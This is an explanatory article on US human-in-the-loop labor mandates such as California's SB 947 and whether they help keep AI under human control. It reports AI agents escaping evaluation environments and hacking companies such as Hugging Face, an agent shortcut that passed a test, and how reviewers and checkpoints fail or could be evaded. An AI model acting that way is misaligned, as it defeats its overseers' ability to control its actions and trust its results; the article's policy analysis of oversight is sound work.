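# Union-backed human-in-the-loop mandates and the control of autonomous AI

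## What the mandates are and what they might achieve

A human-in-the-loop mandate is a rule in a law or union contract that requires a person to take part in what an automated system does. American labor unions have sought such rules for truck cabs, hospital wards, university classrooms and personnel offices, and state legislatures adopted several in 2025 and 2026. It is unclear whether the rules also help keep advanced AI under human control, or whether they protect particular jobs without affecting the development of the most powerful models.

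On September 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 (SB 947), which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker from July 1, 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires an employer that relies primarily on such a system to direct a human to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the system's output or other relevant information.

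The phrase "human in the loop" is older than these labor laws. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three fields. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorizes consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human supplies feedback that a model can learn from. Labor law adds another purpose, which is to protect workers affected by automated decisions and workers whose jobs a machine might take.

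### Three kinds of mandate

An operator rule requires a person to be present and able to take over while a machine runs. The Teamsters, a union with many truck drivers, backed a California bill that would have required a human driver aboard self-driving trucks. Mills Rodrigo (2025), in *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*, reports that Governor Newsom vetoed it twice and that Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

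A review rule requires a person to examine an automated decision before or after it takes effect. Examples include SB 947 and a 2026 Washington State law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a patient a healthcare benefit.

A reserved-task rule requires a person, rather than AI, to perform a task, hold a post or make a final decision. California adopted several such rules in September 2026, including SB 928, which the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) says prohibits replacing California State University faculty with AI.

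Review rules vary widely in what they require. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, surveyed human-in-the-loop bills across the United States and found some that require very little. A 2025 Virginia law requires only some "human involvement" in critical criminal-justice decisions. In Kentucky, whether a public-sector decision needs review depends on the level of risk or the particular use. Some bills only require companies to report whether a human reviewer takes part. Others lift the duty to disclose the use of AI once any person has looked at the document, so that, in Khan's words, "even a cursory review can become an escape clause". A 2026 Illinois nursing bill is near the strict end of the range. It is a reserved-task rule that lists what AI may not do: nursing assessments, care plans, and decisions on triage, admission, discharge or transfer.

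Rules that require human review and rules that reserve tasks for humans can overlap. AB 1979, another California law of 2026, requires licensed health professionals to remain the decision-makers in clinical practice. If a hospital's software drafts the decision and a clinician signs it, the law is in effect a review rule, and its value depends on how carefully the clinician reads the draft.

Many of the new laws concern algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center says there were "literally no rules of the road" for the practice. A limit on algorithmic management counts as a human-in-the-loop mandate when it puts a person between the software and the worker, as SB 947 does. California's companion laws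 against AI that infers workers' emotions and against surveillance in workplace bathrooms don't count, because they ban those uses outright instead of requiring human involvement.

SB 947 applies to automated decision systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the bill, describes these as typically predictive AI systems whose simplified outputs assist or replace human discretion. The statutory definition covers any computation derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation, if the output feeds into decisions that materially affect people. An old statistical formula would qualify, while spam filters, firewalls and calculators do not. AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, fit the definition less well because much of their output is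 actions (editing a file, making a payment, sending a message to another system) rather than scores for someone to use.

### In the loop, on the loop, and the power to refuse

A person is in the loop when the system must wait for that person before continuing, and on the loop when the system runs by itself while the person watches and may step in. The usual label, "human in the loop," covers both arrangements. Khan warns that companies may reassure people by pointing to some human role in a process, while seeking an arrangement in which workers only monitor the automation. A driver in a self-driving truck under an operator rule is mostly on the loop, whereas SB 947 puts its reviewer in the loop, because the employer may not act on an output that nobody could corroborate.

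To have any power, a reviewer needs override authority, which is the right and practical ability to reject or change what the system proposes without penalty. Several bills in Khan's survey grant workers the right to "reject, modify, and override" the machine, and the Right to Override Act, a 2025 federal proposal, would give that right to healthcare workers who use clinical decision software. The practical ability is harder to legislate. An earlier version of a California bill on critical infrastructure prohibited performance metrics that might pressure workers into accepting a model's recommendations. The later version keeps the "unimpeded authority" to override but drops that clause.

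Even a reviewer with full authority may not use it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. This bias, a heavy caseload or a manager's expectations can lead to rubber-stamping, which is approval without real examination. For example, many AI agents now ask their user for permission at step after step, which formally places the user in the loop. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

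### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, describes loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". For this to happen, the systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and be deployed where they have, or can gain, the access to do damage. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could lead to human extinction.

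Ordinary error is different. If a chatbot cites a non-existent precedent in a legal brief, its user can correct the brief and stop using the chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such cases as reliability problems, but adds that agents' failures can cause harm before any human can intervene.

Unfair treatment at work is different again, because it can occur when the software does exactly what its owner wants. Suppose a warehouse company dismisses a packer over a productivity score that ignores her injury. The company controls the system throughout, and her grievance is about how it uses that control. SB 947 addresses this kind of unfairness and mistakes in the data.

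Labor mandates are most closely connected to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control, without any system rebelling or escaping. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, classes this as a form of accidental loss of control and gives the example of a society that has depended on AI for so long that it has lost the skills, or the ability to decide collectively, to switch it off. A rule that keeps nurses assessing patients might plausibly affect passive loss of control. It is much harder to see how it would affect what Gruetzemacher calls adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system deliberately works against its overseers.

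Gruetzemacher also notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses a still wider wording: humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel was responding to an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had all come together in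 a real system. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would probably exclude that incident, since people did halt it. This narrower definition is more useful for judging labor mandates, because the panel's wording would cover even a single driverless truck that ignored its stop command.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined the existing remedy of corporate liability. If they are right, legal duties on companies, such as labor mandates, deserve more attention than they get in the technical literature. It would still matter which company activities those duties cover.

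### Customers, internal use and frontier development

Workplace mandates mostly apply where a business uses an AI product on its staff, patients or students, or in its vehicles. This is deployment to customers, in which a developer sells or releases a model and a business such as a hospital or trucking firm uses it. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including for AI research. Frontier development includes internal use of the most capable models as well as their training and testing, and much of it happens before any customer has access.

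The distinction matters because serious incidents have begun at AI developers. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. A rule about how hospitals or haulage firms use AI would not have applied. SB 947 will bind AI developers in California as employers, for example when one wants to fire an engineer based on a score, but it does not govern the experiments their engineers run.

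### Reach, brake and oversight value

Three measures help show what a mandate contributes to human control. Its reach is the set of AI actions it covers. Its brake is how much it slows or limits autonomous use of AI. Its oversight value is the share of harmful AI actions that the required human notices and stops.

Oversight value is the rate at which the person notices harmful actions multiplied by the rate at which they stop the ones they notice. Suppose software proposes 1,000 dismissals, 50 of them based on a mistake. If the reviewer spots 20 of the 50 and reverses 10 of those, the oversight value is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. Better information or more time per case might raise the first rate, and override authority raises the second. The brake, meaning the delay that review adds, is a separate quantity. Reviewing the 1,000 cases might take an afternoon or two months, and a slow review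 can still miss most of the mistakes.

A mandate can therefore slow a technology without giving anyone much control over it. A trucking company that must keep a driver aboard still has to pay the driver, and so loses much of the saving that made automation attractive, even if the driver has stopped watching the road. As Mitchell and colleagues put it, "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". The faculty rule at California State University is a more extreme case. It completely blocks AI from teaching in a professor's place, which leaves no machine action for a human to oversee.

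Human oversight can also prevent real harm while barely slowing the software. A hospital may run recommendation software at full speed for every patient while a nurse with override authority rejects the occasional dangerous suggestion. An emergency stop likewise causes little delay on the days when nobody needs it.

Human-in-the-loop requirements can sometimes improve safety just by slowing systems down. For the mildest class of accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends automated kill switches, sandboxing (running a system in an isolated environment) and human-in-the-loop checkpoints. Yet his accidental cases include groups of AI systems that interact too fast for people to supervise. A checkpoint could help there because the systems would have to wait at it, even if the person on duty did not understand what they were doing.

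The range of systems a mandate covers limits what its other features can achieve. If a law requiring human review of firings led reviewers to catch every wrongful dismissal, it would help workers a great deal, but it would do very little to prevent loss of control if the dangerous system were a model its developer was testing.

### Who asks for these rules

Unions are the best-known sponsors in the United States, though Khan says that many of the bills come from other sponsors and have broad coalitions behind them, including professional associations and consumer groups. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters co-sponsored SB 947, and unions of nurses, university faculty and teachers sponsored the state's reserved-task laws for their own fields. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, said that the package would "ensure human control over this technology, limit surveillance,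 and put workers first", and in the same statement spoke of winning against AI that takes over jobs. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 over compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

The AFL-CIO, a national federation of 63 unions with roughly 15 million workers, calls for human review of automated decisions and for a right to override AI without retaliation, especially where safety or lives are at stake. It also demands a place for workers and unions in publicly funded AI research, which is the closest its principles come to frontier development.

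## Arguments that required human roles restrain AI, and arguments that they do not

Unions mostly defend these rules as protection for jobs, safety and fair treatment. The argument that the rules also restrain AI draws on work by AI risk researchers and legal scholars. It is based on society's dependence on human labor, workers' power to refuse, the value of delay, and the chance that early laws become models for later ones. Critics dispute each of these points, and some think that requiring a human can make matters worse.

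### Dependence on human labor

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is named for the passive form of loss of control it describes. The paper starts from the claim that economies and governments currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike, but also simply by being necessary. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep them reasonably educated and willing, and companies care what workers want because workers have wages to spend.

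AI could end society's dependence on human labor. About 60 percent of US GDP has gone to labor for over a century, and if machines did most of the work, that money would go elsewhere. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to "rentier states", which are funded by oil revenue and tend to depend less on their people. Companies enriched by AI could also use their wealth to influence law and culture, so people's loss of economic power would spread to those areas too. By the end of this process, people would be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as an existential catastrophe.

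Kulveit and colleagues list possible responses that include requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting AI autonomy in some domains. They expect such measures to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more value is lost by following a rule, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A company that keeps strict human oversight may lose out to a competitor that does not. Countries face the same problem, so the rules would need international coordination to last.

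A hospital that needs nurses because no machine can do their work has to bargain with them whatever the law says. But if it keeps them only because a statute requires it, it can lobby for repeal. The nurses' leverage then depends on the legislature, which is itself one of the institutions that might stop needing people. Kulveit and colleagues warn more generally that using the state to correct the economy leaves people more dependent on the state.

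Even a temporary mandate might preserve human skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in human skills once they think a machine will take over the work, which speeds up the replacement. A student has more reason to train as a nurse if the law will probably still require nurses in ten years.

The strength of this argument depends on how fast AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The rules would matter most at an intermediate pace. If progress stalled, people would stay necessary without any mandate, and if it were very fast, employers and governments might abandon the rules within a few years.

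In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) draw on labor economics to argue that AI safety research concentrates on harmful content, manipulation and existential risks while neglecting AI's effects on people's livelihoods. They call for support for "meaningful labor with human agency". Their argument gives safety researchers a reason to care about work, but it doesn't show that requiring human roles restrains AI.

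### Workers who can refuse

A second argument is that required human roles keep in place people who can refuse wrongful orders. Large-scale wrongdoing has usually needed the cooperation of many people. Some of them will recognize it as wrong, and they can refuse, report it or strike. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states need human agents in their security forces, and that those agents can decline to follow orders. An AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power using AI systems in place of soldiers and officials, would lack this check.

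A rule that requires human approval gives people a chance to refuse. Suppose a city government wanted to cut off benefits to neighborhoods that had voted against it. With fully automated software, a handful of people could do it quietly. If the law required caseworkers to approve each decision, hundreds of them would see the pattern, and any one of them could expose it by calling a newspaper.

A required human role can restrain an AI only if the action is impossible without the person, the person understands what is going on, and a replacement is hard to find. A typical mandate requires only that some human fill the role, so an employer can dismiss a person who refuses and appoint someone more compliant. Giving workers the authority to override the AI without penalty helps prevent this, as does a union, whose members can all refuse at once.

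The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported on a Massachusetts bill, backed by the Teamsters, that would require a safety operator in autonomous vehicles. If such a bill became law, a strike by operators could ground the fleet, whereas driverless vehicles with no such requirement would keep running. The operators would have this power even if they never corrected the vehicle's driving. However, they would probably use it mostly over pay and jobs, and their aims might not always match the public's.

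Refusal would affect advanced AI most directly if it came from workers at AI companies. *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, suggests that the job security in a normal union contract could make employees more likely to raise safety concerns or become whistleblowers. It also gives reasons to doubt that unionizing these companies is feasible. A contributor to the discussion of *What if AI safety employees unionised* mentions both a union drive over military contracts at Google DeepMind in London and talk of "research strikes" among the staff.

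These proposals differ from the mandates unions have won so far. A contract that protects an engineer from dismissal makes it safer for her to report a dangerous experiment, but it doesn't require the company to get her approval before running it. The refusal argument therefore supports strong unions at least as much as it supports human-in-the-loop rules.

### Delay and precedent

Human slowness can itself be useful. *Humans in the Loop*, a 2023 study by law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, calls this a "friction" role, in which a person slows a system down or slows its adoption. Its example is high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells faster than anyone can follow. A regulator could reduce the risk and the competitive advantage of such trading by requiring a human to approve each trade.

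Another argument is that requiring human roles buys time by slowing the adoption of AI as a whole, because the roles add cost and delay for businesses. Researchers and regulators then have longer to learn how to manage AI, and what they learn remains useful after the delay ends. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI development to outpace the institutions that regulate it, which is a reason to want more time.

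How long a mandate delays automation depends on how much it adds to the cost of each action. Suppose a company must pay a monitor $20 an hour to ride in a driverless taxi that makes two trips an hour. The monitor adds $10 to the cost of each trip. If an employer must pay a personnel officer $60 an hour to spend 15 minutes reviewing every dismissal that its software proposes, the review adds $15 to the cost of each dismissal.

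The review costs more per case, but the monitor restrains AI much more. If the fare is $25, the monitor costs 40 percent of it on every trip, which could decide whether the business is viable. Few employers would keep a worker they wanted to dismiss just to save $15. Small changes in wording also matter a great deal. If the law let one monitor watch ten taxis from an office, the cost would fall to $1 a trip, and most of the restraint would be gone.

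The main weakness of the buying-time argument is that a rule slowing the use of AI in taxis and hospitals leaves developers free to go on training stronger models. The rule might reduce their revenue and therefore their investment, but this effect would be small unless mandates covered a large part of the market. Delaying deployment also means losing a chance to find faults while they are still small. And delay only postpones the problem unless somebody uses the time to make AI safer.

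The precedent argument is about preparing the law more than slowing AI. A state that regulates ordinary workplace software has to define its terms, appoint people to enforce the rules and defend those rules in court. Legislators can build on this work when more dangerous systems arrive. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation would have blocked such work, but the US Senate rejected it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the unions' push in the states came after that vote.

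Lawmakers copy one another. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills and guidance documents and found strikingly similar wording among them. Recent privacy laws likewise use Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy act as models.

A law that copies an earlier one also copies its faults. The GDPR restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and critics soon noticed that a token human reviewer could take a decision outside the rule. California's SB 947 uses similar wording, although its corroboration requirement partly closes the gap. A later law that borrowed SB 947's definition of an automated decision system would inherit its poor fit with AI agents. An agency that is good at investigating unfair dismissals would also need different staff to inspect the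 training of an AI model. The precedent argument is a forecast about future legislatures, and it would gain support if a law on frontier AI actually borrowed definitions or inspectors from a labor law.

### The wrong systems, at a price

The simplest objection is that the mandates do not cover frontier development. This objection is very strong if the concern is that a model will escape or attack its developers. It is weaker if the concern is gradual disempowerment, which would happen in the workplaces that the mandates cover. Disagreements about labor rules may therefore stem from disagreements about which danger is greater.

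Critics add that the rules prevent real benefits. Crootof and colleagues describe "warm body" roles, in which a person is kept in the loop to protect their job and their contribution to the result is largely irrelevant. Keeping human truckers at the wheel would save their jobs, they write, but could mean more accidents and more expensive shipping. Protecting a doctor's role is even harder to justify if it leads to more injured patients. Crootof and colleagues also warn that protectionism tends to favor people who already have influence over how a system works.

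Defenders can reply that jobs have value beyond their output. Crootof and colleagues cite the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who argues that meaningful work supports self-worth and community governance, and that wages sustain the economy by paying for consumption. On the gradual disempowerment view, the extra expense also keeps institutions dependent on people. These replies have some force, but anyone who relies on them concedes that the rule's purpose is not to catch the machine's mistakes, and must defend the additional accidents if the machine is safer than the person.

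Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that human reviewers can't keep up with the number of decisions machines make. If a company hired enough reviewers to examine every decision and justify it as their own, they could have made the decisions themselves, and the company would have no need for automation. Clyde concludes that review on this scale is futile. For a union that wants to prevent the automation, however, removing the company's reason to automate is the purpose of the requirement.

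Both sides would benefit from being clearer about what a rule is for. Crootof and colleagues advise policymakers to state which role they want the human to play. A driver who is there to take over in an emergency needs training, rest and something to keep her alert. If she is there to keep her income, she needs none of these, and it is fair to ask whether direct payments would protect that income at lower risk.

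### Responsibility without control

Other critics accept the aim of human control but doubt that the person a mandate requires has any control. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are effectively automatic but include a human as a rubber stamp.

Wagner's examples show how little time or discretion the human can have. The driver of a partly self-driving car needs around 10 seconds for a basic takeover and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 65 miles an hour, the car covers about 950 feet in those first 10 seconds. European border guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge whether a traveler is legitimate. Wagner thinks it very unlikely that a police officer would ignore a lead from software that analyzes passenger records. Facebook's content moderators have a few seconds per item, and algorithms choose the items.

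Quasi-automation is a legal problem as well as a practical one, because many safeguards apply only to fully automated decisions. A company can escape them by adding a person who approves everything the system decides. The affected traveler or user may then be worse off than if no human were involved.

Wagner's answer is to define the conditions for real human agency. He lists seven warning signs:

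- too little time for the task;
- too little training or expertise;
- heavy personal liability if the system fails;
- little support for stressful work;
- a system to which the human must adapt, instead of the reverse;
- missing information;
- authority to change the decision that the human lacks or hardly ever uses.

A law could require the opposite of each. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that rules should require reviewers to show they can override the system, not just be present.

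Frequent use of that authority is a doubtful test, however. Green points out that people often make decisions worse when they override algorithms, and that an algorithm that needs constant correction should be fixed or withdrawn. A reviewer who rejects a third of all recommendations may be vigilant, biased or guessing. Planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewer catches would be more informative.

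A powerless reviewer can also take the blame when an automated system fails. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but Elish writes that a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". It also shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the system.

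Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongfully arrested because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The companies that produced the system blamed the human operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leadership had chosen to use it. Similarly, Boeing first blamed the pilots after two 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people. Investigators later found a design flaw in the automated flight control system, about which Boeing had misled the regulator.

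This objection is mainly about liability, and the remedy is to shift liability away from the human reviewer. Wagner proposes that people with little control should carry little liability, and that a human's presence should not excuse the company. He points to a European aviation regulation that protects front-line staff from punishment for actions in line with their experience and training, except in cases such as gross negligence. Unions have an interest in such clauses because their members would otherwise take the blame. A mandate that requires a reviewer but doesn't mention liability leaves the reviewer exposed to it.

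### Rules that make bad systems acceptable

Crootof and colleagues trace legislators' habit of turning to a human in the loop to lists, first published by the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951, of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). People are good at judgment and machines are fast and consistent, so combining them seems natural. The "MABA-MABA trap" is to assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. It can just as easily have the weaknesses of both, with a slow human delaying a machine that moves too fast for the human to think.

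The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows how a combination of people and machines can fail. The staff took actions that uncovered the reactor core, but they were relying on instruments that showed an open valve as closed and did not show whether water covered the core. Neither better operators nor better machinery would have fixed this without better displays.

Crootof and colleagues want regulators to govern the whole system, including its interface, staffing and training, and they cite railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have done so successfully. They do not conclude that humans should leave the loop. The trap is thus an objection to short mandates that require only human review. A mandate that also specified what the reviewer sees, how long she has and how many cases she handles would largely avoid it.

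Green goes further. He argues that most of the research shows people can't reliably do what oversight policies ask of them, and that the policies then do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias in scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, but allowed judges to consider them as long as they kept their discretion. Green thinks the court should have examined those problems directly, and that relying on judges' discretion eased its worry without solving the problems.

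Human oversight also lets an agency promote an algorithm's strengths while playing down its role in decisions. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of its algorithm for deciding how to help job seekers. When the public objected, the service described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that any planned human review works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Some algorithms would fail at this stage even with a human reviewer.

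Green's argument applies to some labor mandates more than others. Green studied governments, where a promise of human review can decide whether an agency adopts an algorithm at all. Private employers in California could already use software to fire people before SB 947, so the law did not make the practice possible. It could still reduce the pressure for something stronger, such as a ban on particular kinds of scoring. Most of the criticism does not apply to rules that reserve tasks for humans. A law that forbids AI to teach a university course gives no false assurance about AI teachers, because it doesn't permit them. Green's argument is therefore most damaging to review rules, especially those that don't require anyone to evaluate the software's quality.

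### Agents and the arithmetic of review

AI agents make all of these problems harder. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. They argue that to oversee a system effectively, a person must know what it can do, observe what it is doing, control its behavior, and have a chance to intervene in time. Companies tend to provide the chance to intervene, through pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglect the knowledge and observation a person needs to tell when to use them.

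In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

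Checking the steps agents take is slow. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. An overseer who read every message at a normal speed of 240 words a minute would need half an hour to check that one answer. More reliable agents don't necessarily help, because long runs of correct work make people complacent.

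*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that humans cannot approve every action an agent takes. It recommends that humans make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, with fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable.

When a person doesn't see every action, the value of oversight depends on the share of harmful actions the person reviews, as well as the rates at which they notice and override them. Suppose that agents attempt 200 harmful actions.

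| Arrangement | Reviewed | Noticed | Overridden | Stopped, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried review of everything | 100% | 30% | 80% | 48 |
| Careful review of everything | 100% | 70% | 95% | 133 |
| Careful review of a random 5% | 5% | 70% | 95% | about 7 |
| Careful review of a selection that includes 60% of the harmful actions | 60% | 70% | 95% | about 80 |

Better conditions for reviewers nearly triple the number of harmful actions they stop, from 48 to 133. But careful reviewers who see a random 5 percent of actions stop very few harmful ones, far fewer than hurried reviewers who see every action. Careful reviewers would need to see about 36 percent of the harmful actions to stop as many as the hurried reviewers do.

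The last row shows the intended result of the Singapore proposal. If the checkpoints cover the dangerous actions, careful reviewers can check a small part of the agents' work and still stop more of them than hurried reviewers who check everything. This depends on knowing in advance which actions are dangerous. Deleting a database is easy to flag, but the fruit fly shortcut would have passed any checkpoint that screened only for risky commands. An agent trying to avoid notice would presumably choose actions that looked routine.

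The shares also change over time. Mitchell and colleagues apply an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the more its operator's skills fade, so the operator is least prepared when most needed. A nurse who notices 70 percent of bad recommendations in her first year of using the software might notice fewer in her fifth. Careless approval could also affect the AI itself, because developers commonly train models on human feedback and a model could learn from approvals that nobody had thought about. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which poor oversight feeds back into training.

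The replies to these objections are practical. Passi and Singh want employers to give overseers time, training and relevant expertise, and to specify who may halt an agent or revoke its access. They also want builders to make it easy to trace a result back to the steps that produced it. Mitchell and colleagues also propose deliberate pauses in the software, rotation of staff to protect their attention, and processes that preserve their skills. The World Economic Forum compares the need to preserve skills to pilots' need to fly regularly without the autopilot.

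An employer that rotates its reviewers, trains them and has them practice without the software will pay considerably more than one that hires a person to click "approve". The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe favors the cheaper reviewer, so a mandate that leaves these conditions to the employer will tend to result in the 30 percent rather than the 70.

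## What the laws and union contracts require of the human

California's SB 947 leaves most of those conditions to the employer. It requires "a human" to check a dismissal but doesn't specify what that person must know about the job, how long the check should take or how many cases one reviewer may handle. It defines more precisely when an employer needs the check and what happens if the check fails.

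### How SB 947 works

An employer must corroborate a decision only when it relies primarily on an automated system's output, so it has no duty to review anything when the software is only one consideration among several.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, does not define "primarily". If a manager fires a driver after looking at his productivity score and reading two customer complaints, the company can argue that the complaints mattered more than the score and that it therefore didn't need a reviewer.

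Another clause makes that argument harder to win. Once the other side in a legal proceeding shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. Outsiders can rarely find out how much weight a manager gave to a score, so this clause probably helps workers more than a precise definition would. A cautious employer will review every case that involved software and keep a record.

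The reviewer may consult personnel files, supervisors' evaluations, work samples or witness interviews, but need not look beyond the system's own data. This weakens the check considerably, because the data that produced a misleading score will usually support it. In the case of the warehouse packer whose productivity score ignores her injury, scanner records would confirm that she packed few boxes, and a reviewer who stopped there would corroborate the score without learning why she was slow. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the law required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", but the final law omits this stricter duty.

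If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to make the decision. This gives the reviewer a veto over the score, though not over the dismissal, which the employer may still justify on other grounds. A conscientious reviewer could reject the packer's score as incomplete. However, the law does not require her to look for the missing information, and it does not expressly protect her if her boss dislikes the result. Its ban on retaliation covers employees who use their rights under the law or help to enforce it. A reviewer who kept rejecting scores might be covered, but her employer could argue that she was bad at her job.

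The dismissed worker receives a written notice with the decision. The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output, and it must name a contact. The worker can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the personal data the system used, but the law provides no appeal.

The state labor commissioner and public prosecutors may enforce the law. Workers cannot sue under it themselves, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office noted in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), so a fired worker has to persuade an official to take up the case. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and officials can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees.

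Whether a $500 penalty deters employers from skipping reviews depends on how often officials catch them. If a review costs $15, as in the earlier example of the personnel officer, and the penalty is the only risk, an employer saves money on average by skipping reviews when officials catch fewer than 3 percent of violations (15 ÷ 500). Injunctions, punitive damages, or a second penalty for failing to send the notice would lower that threshold.

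Unions can also waive SB 947 by contract. The law does not apply to parties whose contract clearly waives it, sets wages and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". A strong union could use this to get better terms than the law provides, but because the law sets no minimum for that protection, a weak union could give up the statute for very little.

### What the sponsors gave up after the first veto

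SB 947 was the second attempt at such a law. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in October 2025, objecting in his veto message that its notice requirements were unfocused and covered even harmless tools. The final text of the vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), is stricter than the enacted law in some ways and less strict in others.

| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (enacted) |
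|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | 30 days before the employer first uses a system | None |
| List of systems in use | Employer must keep one | None |
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Worker's access to data | Copy of the last 12 months of data | Description of the data |
| Customer ratings | May not be a system's only or main input for employment decisions | No limit |
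| What the reviewer examines | The output and any other relevant information | The system's own data or other relevant information |
| If the reviewer disagrees | No stated consequence | Employer may not use the output |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | Employer must prove compliance or lack of primary reliance |

The most serious change from SB 7 to SB 947 is probably the loss of coverage for contractors. SB 7 expressly covered "deactivation", in which a ride-hailing or delivery company blocks a worker's account. SB 947 still uses the word in its burden-of-proof clause, apparently left over from an earlier draft, but its duties concern the discipline and termination of employees. A driver whom a platform classifies as a contractor would first have to show that she is an employee.

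SB 7's notice provisions would also have covered far more uses of management software. They applied to decisions about pay, schedules, assignments, promotions and productivity requirements, which affect workers every day. SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal, which are comparatively rare.

The comparison is less one-sided on human control. Under SB 7, a reviewer would have had to look at other relevant information and might well have found the packer's injury in her personnel file, but the company could still have fired her based on the score. Under SB 947, the reviewer may never open the file, but if the reviewer does and judges the score incomplete, the company cannot use it. SB 7 would probably have led reviewers to notice mistakes more often, while SB 947 does more to ensure that their objections affect the decision. The value of oversight depends on both, so neither bill does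 well on its own.

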